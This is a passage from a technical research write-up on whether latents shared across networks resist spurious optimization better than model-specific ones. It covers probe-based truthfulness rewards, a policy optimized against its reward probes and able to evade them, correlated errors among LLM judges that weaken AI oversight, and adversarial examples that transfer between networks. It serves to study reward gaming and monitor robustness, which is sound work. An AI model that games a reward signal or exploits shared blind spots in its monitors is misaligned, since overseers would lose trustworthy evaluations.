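4. If the policy retracts or corrects the claim, the probe for that kind of response estimates the probability that the response has resolved the problem. That estimate is multiplied by two scores from the original model, for legibility and for staying on topic. The product is the reward.

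Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Training could therefore raise the reward only by changing the text, not by changing how the network represents a given text. Without this precaution, the policy might have learned to represent its uncertainty in ways the probe could not detect.

The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, as judged by Gemini. The policy making fewer false claims initially contributed 10 points, its retractions and corrections contributed 13, and placing these in the answer as the model was writing contributed 35 by making the rest of the answer more careful. The 58% also includes the effect of best-of-32 selection of the responses with the same probes. When corrections were not placed in the answer, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved when the probes flagged its claims and its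 corrections went into the answer. Much of the 58% therefore comes from monitoring, and a smaller part from optimizing the reward.

The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the gains did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. Gemini picked the trained policy's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

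Prasad and colleagues checked whether each kind of probe stayed accurate. The probe that detects false claims was not a training target. On validation data, it separated true from false claims with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the trained policy's own activations and text, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of the false ones. The policy was optimized against the probes that supplied the reward. The proportion of corrections and retractions that Gemini judged successful rose during training and did not collapse within the 360 steps. When the reward probes were used to pick the best of 32 responses, success rates were the same whether the activations came from the original or the trained model, though this was tested with a single seed.

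In a separate test without any training, Prasad and colleagues used the probes to pick the best of up to 256 responses. Success was still improving at 256 and was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own responses in words. The probes therefore kept working under all the optimization the study applied. But the legibility and on-topic scores limited how strange the text could get, and Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so the results would not reveal any blind spot of Gemini's. The researchers say that further optimization might make the probes easier to evade.

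All the features came from one network. Prasad and colleagues note that this network need not be the one being trained, but they did not look for the same features in a second network, so their probes are neither shared nor model-specific in the sense needed here.

Other work on feature-based rewards also studies one model at a time. *SAEPO* (2026) uses SAE latents to decide which tokens of an answer get credit in reinforcement learning. *SAFER* (2025) identifies the safety-related latents in a reward model, and *reward-lens* (2026) breaks down a reward model's score into the contributions of its latents. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an SAE into the reward model.

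### Building an arm with matched latents

In the text version of the dog experiment, a language model could write short stories and be rewarded for activating a latent that is active on text about dogs. Repeating the names of breeds without telling a story about a dog would be a spurious solution. The reward would come from a shared latent in one arm and a model-specific latent in another.

Choosing latents by their correlation with a reward would be a mistake. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked SAE latents during training and found that those rising most consistently with the reward responded mainly to paragraph breaks, headings and markers between reasoning steps. One latent for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) sorted texts by reward and found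 that high-reward texts were also longer, so latents that separate the two groups may only be detecting length. Layout latents probably recur in many language models, since most training text has paragraphs, and an experiment with a shared group full of them would measure how easy it is to add line breaks.

It would be safer to choose latents by how well they detect a labelled property on texts of similar length and layout. The experimenter could then build the arm in these steps:

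1. Take four language models from different developers and keep them frozen. Train several SAEs on each and match their latents by correlation.
2. Run every answer through each model. Tokens differ between models, so average the latent over all the tokens of the answer within each model first:
$$r_m(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma_m}\left(\frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m}q^m_t-\mu_m\right)$$
Here $q^m_t$ is the encoder's raw score for the latent at token $t$, $T_m$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token average on ordinary answers.
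3. Use $r_m$ from one model as the reward in the single-model arms, and the mean or the minimum over the four models in the averaged arms.
4. Let the same policy write the answers in every arm, and optimize with best-of-n first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

Each way of combining token scores into a reward can be exploited differently. A sum grows with length, so an answer three times as long that mentions dogs at the same rate would score three times as high. With a maximum, one well-chosen word can be enough for a high score. An average avoids both problems but favours short answers that contain little besides dogs.

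The raw score in step 2 prevents a problem with ties. If the latent is active in only 2% of ordinary stories, then with $n=16$ all 16 answers would have a reward of zero 72% of the time, and best-of-n would pick one at random. The KL formula would still give 1.8 nats, even though the search had applied almost no pressure on most prompts. A rarer latent would look more robust for that reason alone.

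| Part of the experiment | Nearest published work |
|---|---|
| Matching latents across language models | SharedSAE, with four models |
| Reward from a frozen model's activations | Prasad and colleagues, with probes on one model |
| Reward averaged over model families | Rentschler and Roberts, with yes-or-no judgements |
| SAE latents as a signal in reinforcement learning | *SAEPO*, without matching across models |
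| Matched latent as the reward | None found |
| Matched and unmatched latents compared at equal pressure | None found |

Best-of-n is the natural place to start because all the arms can choose from the same answers. With 500 prompts and 1,000 answers each, the experimenter would generate half a million stories once, run them through the four models, and then compute every arm at every $n$ up to 1,000. Using the same answers also removes much of the random variation between arms. Reinforcement learning needs a separate run for each arm, value of $\lambda$ and seed, so five arms, five values and three seeds would take 75 runs for a single pair of latents. But best-of-1,000 reaches only 5.9 nats, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the large differences between degrees of independence appeared only under reinforcement learning.

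## Judging which solutions are spurious

Each arm of the comparison produces hundreds of images or stories that strongly activate a latent, and a judge has to decide which are really about dogs. There are four kinds of judge, and each misses different failures.

| Judge | What it catches | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Noise, adversarial examples, and lawns without a dog | Cents per verdict, plus careful instructions | Features without a name, leading questions |
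| Held-out model | Errors peculiar to the optimized model | Almost nothing | Errors it has in common with the optimized model |
| Gold score | Gradual loss of quality as pressure rises | Training a large model on many labels | Wherever the gold model differs from what people want |
| Synthetic data | Every failure, because the true answer is known | Training all the networks from scratch | Results may not carry over to real networks |

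Whichever judge the experimenter picks, somebody first has to write down what the feature tracks on ordinary data, because a solution is spurious only relative to that property. For example, a picture of a lawn is a correct solution for a latent that responds to grass, but it would count as a failure if the experimenter had mislabelled the latent "dog".

### How crowd workers labelled features

Singla and Feizi's *Salient Imagenet* (2021) describes a cheap way to label features. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five neurons in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that contributed most to predicting the class, giving 1,160 neuron-class pairs. For each pair, Mechanical Turk workers saw five images that strongly activated the neuron, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images that a search had altered to raise the activation further.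 They also saw a definition of the class and three photographs of it. The workers judged whether the neuron's focus was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason.

Singla and Feizi had five workers answer each question and used the majority answer. A neuron counted as "core" for a class if it focused on the object and as "spurious" otherwise. The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, all five neurons were spurious.

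The wording of the question affected workers' answers. An early version defined a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog is still recognizable without them. The final version asked whether the attribute was part of the object's definition. In the dog experiment, a similar change of wording could change the spurious rate even if the images stayed the same.

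The method cannot find cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender. It is also weak evidence that people read optimized images well, since workers mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times in their written reasons and the optimized copies only 29 times. The gap is partly because the instructions recommended the copies only for unclear heatmaps.

### Newer ways to find misleading cues

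In several newer methods, a model proposes the cues and people, if involved, only check them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from the errors of models that answer questions about images. People confirm which errors come from a misleading cue, and an image generator makes ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. *SpurLens* (2025) ranks images by how clearly an object detector finds a proposed cue, and the detector was compared with human annotators on 45 classes. *SPELUNKA* (2026) recovered the water and forest backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset where background correlates with bird type, without using labels for either.

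For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates cues that are merely in the data from cues that a classifier uses. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. The pipeline keeps a pattern if its association with a label is significant after correction for the number of patterns tested and also holds on held-out data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the pipeline measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

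Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both learned from the same examples. On a sentiment task, the pipeline found associations in the data but no pattern that the classifier relied on.

The same editing test would suit the text version of the dog experiment. If a story that activates the latent contains a list of breeds, an editor can delete the list, keep the dog in the plot and measure the activation again. A collapse would mean that the list had been activating the latent. Because language models both propose the patterns and check the edits, the test can miss cues that those models overlook.

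### Asking people about the optimized images

Labelling a feature is easier than judging the input a search produces for it. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) gave 58 participants three tasks with optimized images: rating how well an image fits a given word, rating how well it fits photographs that activate the same neuron, and describing it without a hint. They note that the first task is the most biased, because the word reveals what the image should show.

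Judges who see the label "dog" above a patch of brown noise may well find a muzzle in it. The safest way to measure the spurious rate is therefore to have judges describe each image in their own words, without seeing the label. They should also not know which arm of the experiment an image comes from, and the experiment should include real photographs to measure how often judges miss an ordinary dog.

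Human judgment remains the reference for features with an everyday name. For other features, such as DinoV2's latents for tilted scenes, the second task is more suitable because judges only have to compare the optimized image with photographs that activate the latent.

### Why a related model is a circular judge

A network can't reliably judge images that were optimized against it. Görgün and colleagues tested DeepInversion, an earlier method for making images of a class. DenseNet121, the network the images were optimized against, classified all of them as intended, but CLIP did so for only 10%. CLIP correctly classified 71% of real photographs that DenseNet121 had classified correctly, so most of the gap between the two networks was due to the generated images.

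Held-out models can also give different results from one another. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* tested images optimized against one vision transformer on six other classifiers. ConvNeXt assigned 96% of the images to the intended class, while VGG16 assigned only 64%. Counting the remaining images as spurious would give a rate of 4% with ConvNeXt and 36% with VGG16.

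A more serious problem is that the comparison can be circular. A feature counts as shared because many models have it, so a judge from the same model family probably has it too, along with any weakness common to the family. The judge may then classify a noise pattern that activates the shared dog latent as a dog. It usually won't make this mistake with a noise pattern that exploits a model-specific latent, because it doesn't have that latent. The judging is therefore biased toward the shared arm, even if both arms fail equally often.

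Invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose 40% of the solutions in each arm are spurious and the judge accepts every genuine solution. If it also accepts 70% of the spurious solutions in the shared arm but only 20% of those in the model-specific arm, the measured spurious rates are 12% and 32%. Shared features then appear better only because of the judge's errors.

In general, let $r$ be the true spurious rate, $a$ the fraction of spurious solutions that the judge accepts, and $b$ the fraction of genuine ones that it rejects. The measured rate is

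$$m=r(1-a)+(1-r)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{m-b}{1-a-b}$$

An experimenter can estimate $a$ and $b$ by having people judge a random sample from each arm, and then correct the measured rates. Each arm needs its own estimates because the bias comes from the difference between their values of $a$. When $a$ is large, small errors in estimating it change the corrected rate substantially. In the example, estimating $a$ as 0.65 or 0.75 instead of 0.70 would put the true rate in the shared arm at 34% or 48%.

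### Evidence from language models that judge other models

This circularity has not been tested directly for shared features, but language models used as judges show the same pattern. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially related ones, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and the judged model's similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

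Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten judges made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which is about 3.5 for these ten. Judges from three leading developers (a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 judges. Another kind of automatic judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares language models with models built specifically for making such decisions, and its 2026 results show that the two kinds make correlated errors.

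Mixing very different judges made their errors more independent. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading judges alone were more accurate, reaching 93.3% by majority vote compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

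### Choosing a judge that is independent enough

The obvious remedy is a judge that differs from the models defining the shared features in more ways than those models differ from each other. If a dog latent recurs across random seeds, a network with another architecture and other training data may be different enough. If it recurs across architectures, datasets and objectives, hardly any model differs in a new way. The more widely a feature is shared, the harder it is to find an independent model to judge it, and the more the experiment needs people or synthetic data.

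A gold score, like the gold reward model in the text experiments, removes the circularity only because the experiment treats it as the truth. For images, the equivalent would be a dog detector trained on many human labels, ideally including labelled failures from earlier searches. Without those failures in its training data, the detector could accept the same noise as the networks being tested.

Two comparisons of automatic judges with people are encouraging, but neither used optimized inputs, which are harder to judge. In *C2R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted when SAE latents would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74, though the comparison covered only 30 latents. In *Less is Enough* (2026), two annotators confirmed 84–86% of the latents GPT-4o-mini had selected as relevant to a task. They checked only the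 selected latents, so the figure doesn't account for relevant ones the model missed.

### A synthetic test with known causes

Synthetic data removes the need for a judge's opinion. Nobody seems to have run the following test, but most of its parts exist.

1. Make inputs of 64 numbers from 20 causes. Each cause has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and is present in a tenth of the inputs with varying strength. One of them is "dog". Add noise, so that no cause is easy to detect.
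2. Add a distractor, "grass", with a direction of its own. It appears in 90% of the inputs with a dog and 10% of those without.
3. Train eight networks, with different seeds and architectures, to report which causes are present. Because of the noise, grass is a useful clue to dogs.
4. Train several SAEs on each network, match the latents by correlation and sort them into shared and model-specific ones.
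5. On fresh data, measure how strongly each latent's activation follows every cause and the distractor.
6. Maximize each latent, and calculate how much dog the resulting input $x^{*}$ contains.

The last step is simple because of how the first step builds the inputs. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the dog direction, with length 1, the amount of dog in any input is $V(x)=\mathbf{w}\cdot x$. This value is exact even for inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a human judge might be unsure.

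The experimenter should run the test in two versions. In one, all eight networks learn from data with the same distractor. In the other, each network's data pairs dogs with a different distractor, such as grass, sofas or leads. If only the second version leaves more dog in the shared latents after optimization, then using shared latents protects against shortcuts specific to one network but not against those common to all the training data.

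A simplified calculation for an averaged objective shows why the versions should differ. Suppose the dog latent in each of four networks responds to an input with 0.8 times the amount of dog plus 0.6 times the amount of its distractor. A search that moves the input a distance of 5 in the steepest direction adds 4 units of dog and 3 of distractor. Averaging the four latents changes nothing if they have the same distractor. If each has a different one, the average responds to each distractor with a weight of 0.15, and the same search adds about 4.7 units of dog.

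### Scoring latents against the truth

Existing synthetic studies usually generate a model's activations directly and train SAEs on them, without training a network first. They know the true direction of every feature and can therefore score an SAE with the mean correlation coefficient. For learned directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ and true directions $\mathbf{b}_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{\lvert\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_j\rvert}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}_j\rVert}$$

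where $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of $n$ learned directions with true ones. *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 set of synthetic activations, uses this score, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes another for the same data, an F1 score for whether a latent is active exactly when its true feature is present. The dog test would have to rely on scores of the second kind. Its true directions lie in the input, and each trained network represents them in its own way.

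In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used the first score to test whether agreement between SAEs indicates that their features are true. They generated 50,000 eight-dimensional activations, each combining three of 16 true features, and trained SAEs on them with five seeds. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true directions, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. The score between seeds rose and fell with the score against the true directions. This supports using sharedness as an indicator of truth, but the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true features, and the TopK SAEs also had the right number of latents active at a time.

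SAEs recover fewer true features in harder synthetic settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites recovery rates of 7% to 43% across SAE types in one synthetic setting, and notes that these rates also depend on the rule used to match learned features to true ones. Good reconstruction in a synthetic test therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features.

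The distractor also complicates scoring. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns that when true directions are similar, one learned direction can resemble several of them. If the directions for dog and grass had a cosine similarity of 0.7, a latent that had learned only grass would still count as a match for dog at the usual threshold. Dog and grass should therefore often occur together but have directions at right angles.

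True causes can also be missing from the list of single latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, this happened to the planted features that lay in one plane. The experimenter should plant several breeds in one plane and measure how often the matching procedure wrongly classifies them as model-specific.

Gerasimov and colleagues also describe a check for features lost in this way. It uses only activations $\mathbf{h}$ for which exactly one unstable latent is active. Subtracting the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ and adding back the unstable latent's contribution $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ gives

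$$\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}+\hat{\mathbf{g}}\approx\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the true feature, provided that the SAE has reconstructed everything else correctly. The results from many activations form clusters around the true features. Replacing the unstable directions with the cluster centres brought them much closer to the planted ones. The check needs the number of planted features in the plane, which is available in a synthetic test but not in a real network.

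### Three outcomes to measure

The spurious rate at a fixed pressure is the simplest outcome, but it depends on whether the denominator is all searches or only successful ones, meaning those that reach the required activation. Suppose, with invented figures, that each arm runs 100 searches. In the shared arm, 90 succeed and 27 of those are spurious. In the model-specific arm, 60 succeed and 24 of those are spurious. The shared arm then has the lower spurious rate among successful searches (30% against 40%) but the higher rate among all searches (27% against 24%). The experimenter should use successful searches as the denominator and report separately how many searches succeeded.

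The gap between proxy gain and true gain uses more information than a yes-or-no verdict. With $P(p)$ for the average activation at pressure $p$ and $V(p)$ for the average true value, both in standard deviations on ordinary inputs, it is

$$\Delta(p)=\big[P(p)-P(0)\big]-\big[V(p)-V(0)\big]$$

The third outcome is the pressure at which $V(p)$ is highest. The following invented figures show all the quantities except the spurious rate.

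| Pressure | Proxy gain, both arms | True gain, shared | True gain, model-specific | Gap, shared | Gap, model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

True value $V$ peaks at a pressure of 4 for the shared features and 2 for the model-specific ones. The peak's location is the least certain of the three outcomes, since a little noise can move the highest point to a neighbouring level. If $V$ is still rising at the last level, no peak occurred within the range.

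### How many solutions and features

Suppose the true spurious rates are 40% for model-specific features and 30% for shared ones. To detect this difference with a probability of 80%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.4\cdot0.6+0.3\cdot0.7\big]}{(0.4-0.3)^2}\approx 353$$

solutions, if all of them are independent. They will not be if several come from the same feature. Ten searches on one latent often end at similar images, so the judge tends to give them the same verdict. The intra-feature correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if all solutions from a feature get the same verdict. With $k$ solutions per feature and a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by the factor $1+(k-1)\rho$, the same expression that reduces the effective number of judges.

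An invented but plausible correlation of 0.3 gives the following numbers for each arm.

| Solutions per feature | Factor | Solutions needed | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 777 | 156 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,306 | 131 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 3,424 | 115 |

Running more searches on the same features soon stops helping, because the experiment would need about 106 features in each arm even with unlimited solutions per feature. At Singla and Feizi's rate of $0.10 per answer, five verdicts on each of the 2,612 solutions (1,306 per arm) would cost about $1,300. Finding 131 well-matched pairs of features would probably cost more.

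An imperfect judge further increases the number of solutions needed. If it accepts 20% of spurious solutions and rejects 10% of genuine ones in both arms, the measured rates of spurious solutions become 38% and 31% instead of 40% and 30%. The basic requirement then roughly doubles, from 353 solutions to about 720.

Each feature has to count as one observation, or the analysis will overstate the evidence. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers. The difference between the two sets of answers was significant when a test counted all 1,000 votes as independent ($z=2.03$), but not when it counted each pair once ($z=1.52$).

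### Choices to fix in advance

Many of these choices can change the result, so the experimenter should write them down before the first search:

- the models and the matching threshold that make a feature shared or model-specific;
- the property that each feature tracks, written by people who don't know which group the feature belongs to;
- the judge, the exact question, and the treatment of images that a judge calls unclear;
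- the search settings, the levels of pressure, and the activation that a search must reach to count as successful;
- one main outcome at one level of pressure, with the others as secondary results;
- the number of features, the number of solutions for each, and the statistical test.

A small pilot can estimate the intra-feature correlation and find a useful range of optimization pressures. It should use features that are not in the main experiment, because otherwise the experimenter could choose the pressure at which the main experiment's features happen to differ most.

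## Faults that independently trained models share

Networks can agree because they have learned the same fact about the world or because they make the same mistake, and matching their features does not show which. This is the most serious objection to the prediction, because averaging over models and judging with held-out models also depend on networks making different mistakes.

### Adversarial examples that transfer

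Researchers have known since 2014 that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including some with a different architecture or different training data, so a quirk of a single training run could not explain this transfer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks share faults because they rely on similar non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Suppose a faint texture, too weak for people to notice, appears mostly in the dog pictures of a photo collection. Detecting the texture makes any network trained on the collection more accurate, so many networks will learn to detect it. An attack that adds the texture to a photograph of a cat then fools all of them.

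A detector for this texture would be a shared shortcut, and such features could make the shared group do worse than the model-specific one. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that the texture belongs to one collection of photographs and not to dogs, so networks trained on other photographs would not learn it. That is true only if the other photographs lack the texture, and two collections taken from the same websites and compressed by the same software might well share it.

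### Features that share space in a layer

A second explanation concerns how networks store features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more features than a layer has dimensions. Such a layer can't give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others, so the directions overlap, and this arrangement is called superposition. The cost is interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others. For unit-length directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ and feature activations $a_i$, the value that the network reads off for feature $j$ is

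$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top\mathbf{h}=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is the interference. On ordinary inputs the sum stays small because few features are active at once. A search isn't limited to such inputs, so it can activate many features together and make the sum large.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clear photograph of a dog gives a reading of 3, and that the dog direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, such as brickwork and bicycle wheels. An ordinary photograph activates two or three of these features, which adds a few tenths to the reading. An optimized image that activates all 50 at strength 1 gives a reading of 5 with no dog in it. The same image also gives a reading of 5 on a second network with the same overlaps. If the second network's dog direction instead has an overlap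 of 0.1 with 25 of the features and −0.1 with the other 25, the contributions cancel and the reading is 0.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then name the class with the most evidence. Because the researchers know the rule, they can recompute the correct answer after an attack without a judge. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

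They also worked out the best attack in advance. If $\mathbf{W}_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ are the directions from which the network reads off classes $j$ and $k$, the small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that does most to turn a $j$ into a $k$ satisfies

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}\propto\mathbf{W}_e^\top(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

An input for a third class therefore changes too, by an amount that depends on how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the other two directions. Gradient search found attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this prediction, compared with zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network could keep the directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

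The researchers then made attacks on one network and tried them on another that differed only in its random seed. They varied which inputs tended to be active together in the training data.

| Inputs active together in the training data | Arrangement of the features in different seeds | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None, all independent | Varies widely | 5% (± 5) |
| Fixed pairs of classes | Partly the same | 33% (± 18) |
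| Neighbouring classes in a circular order | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% (± 11) |

Each row is based on 45 pairs of networks, and both networks in a pair learned from data with the same statistics. The 5% comes from data that leave the arrangement of the features to chance, and it does not measure the effect of training two networks on data with different statistics. Strong correlations in the data lead the networks to arrange the features in the same way, so they have the same weaknesses.

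In the dog experiment, then, shared data statistics alone can produce shared weaknesses. Ten networks trained from different seeds on the same photographs may all overlap "dog" with the same unrelated features. The correlation between their errors could then be close to 1, and averaging over them would do almost nothing. Changing the architecture might not help either if the data determine the overlaps. Changing the correlations in the data is more promising, as in the version of the synthetic test that pairs dogs with a different distractor in each network's data. Stevinson and colleagues did not test pairs of networks trained on different correlations, so it is unknown how much this reduces transfer.

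Real images seem to behave more like the strongly correlated data. In vision transformers trained on four small image datasets, the pattern of overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 between seeds, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. These figures cover only the class directions at the end of the network, and the transfer rates in the table come from the artificial task.

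It is also unclear how much of the problem superposition explains in ordinary networks. When a network had only two dimensions to represent the ten classes of one dataset, the overlaps predicted which other classes an attack would affect, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. In a network without a narrow layer, strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 because the network used only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that all vulnerability comes from it.

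Defenders of the prediction can reasonably reply that interference also affects model-specific features, and that the prediction only compares the two groups. Interference may even affect shared features less. In the model Dravid and colleagues proposed for shared neurons, a network represents its most important features with neurons that encode almost nothing else, and mixes the other features together. If directions work the same way, a widely shared dog feature would overlap less with other features than a rare model-specific feature would.

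The synthetic test could show whether the objection or this reply is right if its networks have layers with fewer than 20 dimensions for the 20 causes. With wider layers, the networks could avoid superposition. The reply is right if shared latents lose less of the planted "dog" even when all the networks learn from the same distractor.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

So far, the search has changed the image. An experimenter could instead change a layer's activation vector directly, which takes less compute because the search can skip the earlier layers. Whether a fault seems to be shared depends heavily on this choice, as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows with two networks that compute exactly the same function.

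Let the first network compute $f(x)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its activation vector with $H$ entries. The second network has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^\top\mathbf{w}$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. The matrices cancel in the dot product, so both networks give the same output for every input. An attack on the input of one network therefore transfers perfectly to the other.

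Now add the same vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activations of each network. The first network's output changes by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and the second's by

$$(Q^\top\mathbf{w})\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}=\mathbf{w}\cdot(Q\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

These are equal only if $Q$ preserves the part of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that lies along $\mathbf{w}$. In the earlier example with two neurons and a rotation of about 53 degrees, moving the activations along the first network's feature direction would have 0.6 times the effect in the second network. In a large layer, a random rotation nearly eliminates the effect. The ratio of the effect in the second network to the effect in the first has mean zero and variance $1/H$, so with 512 dimensions its standard deviation is about 0.04. The attack would lower the second network's feature as often as raise it.

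Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in random seed, and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. Perturbations of the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. Perturbations of the activations mostly failed on other networks, but occasionally succeeded at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. Optimizing against up to seven networks at once made no apparent difference. Attacks on activations did transfer between language models that were fine-tuned from the same original and had nearly identical internal geometry.

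The proof covers only networks that differ by a linear map, and the researchers acknowledge that real networks differ in other ways too. The limits on the image perturbations were also large, from 0.25 to 1.0 per pixel value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest limit was about 16 times the 4/255 used as a strict test below, and the perturbations could have added visible parts of the target class.

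The search in the dog experiment should therefore change the image or the text. If it changed activations instead, a solution could fail in a second network only because the axes differ, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the networks share no faults. An optimized activation vector may also correspond to no possible image, so human judges would have nothing to look at. The averaged arms also have to feed the same object to every model, which is only possible with an input.

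The proof also limits what we can conclude from a transferred image. Two networks that compute the same function share all their faults, even if their activations are very different. If an image optimized for one network's dog latent also activates another network's dog latent, both networks may still be wrong about that image.

### Similarity scores as a warning sign

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the CKA similarity of 20 convolutional networks with how often 14 kinds of attack transferred between them. They tried several correlation measures and found no strong or consistent relationship. The average CKA between networks was 0.45, with a range of 0.32 to 0.57. CKA may therefore not be a reliable way to identify networks with few faults in common before any search.

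A decision tree seemed to do better. It predicted 96% of the success rates to within one percentage point for attacks that use only the network's outputs and aim at a chosen wrong class, but only about 3% for attacks that use the network's gradients. Even the 96% is weak evidence for a link. Success rates in the first group hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the tree also received the number of layers in each network, which may have been enough to identify the network. Oddly, one standard attack transferred 75% of the time when it aimed at a chosen wrong class and 46% when any wrong class would do, although the first task should be harder.

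CKA is therefore a poor way to choose the other networks for the averaged arms. Experimenters would do better to measure shared faults directly, by optimizing against each candidate network in a pilot and testing the results on the others.

### Adversarially trained networks fool each other

Adversarial training seems to be only a partial solution. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from adversarially trained ("robust") networks were easier for people and for other networks to recognize, but *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that robust networks are also the best source of attacks on other robust networks.

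They trained 36 architectures adversarially on ImageNet and compared them with standard versions. For the main test, they attacked four small networks of each kind and showed the altered images to eight larger networks of each kind. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 (16/255). The table gives the larger networks' accuracy on the altered images, so a lower number means the attack transferred better.

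| Source of the attack | Accuracy of robust targets | Accuracy of standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

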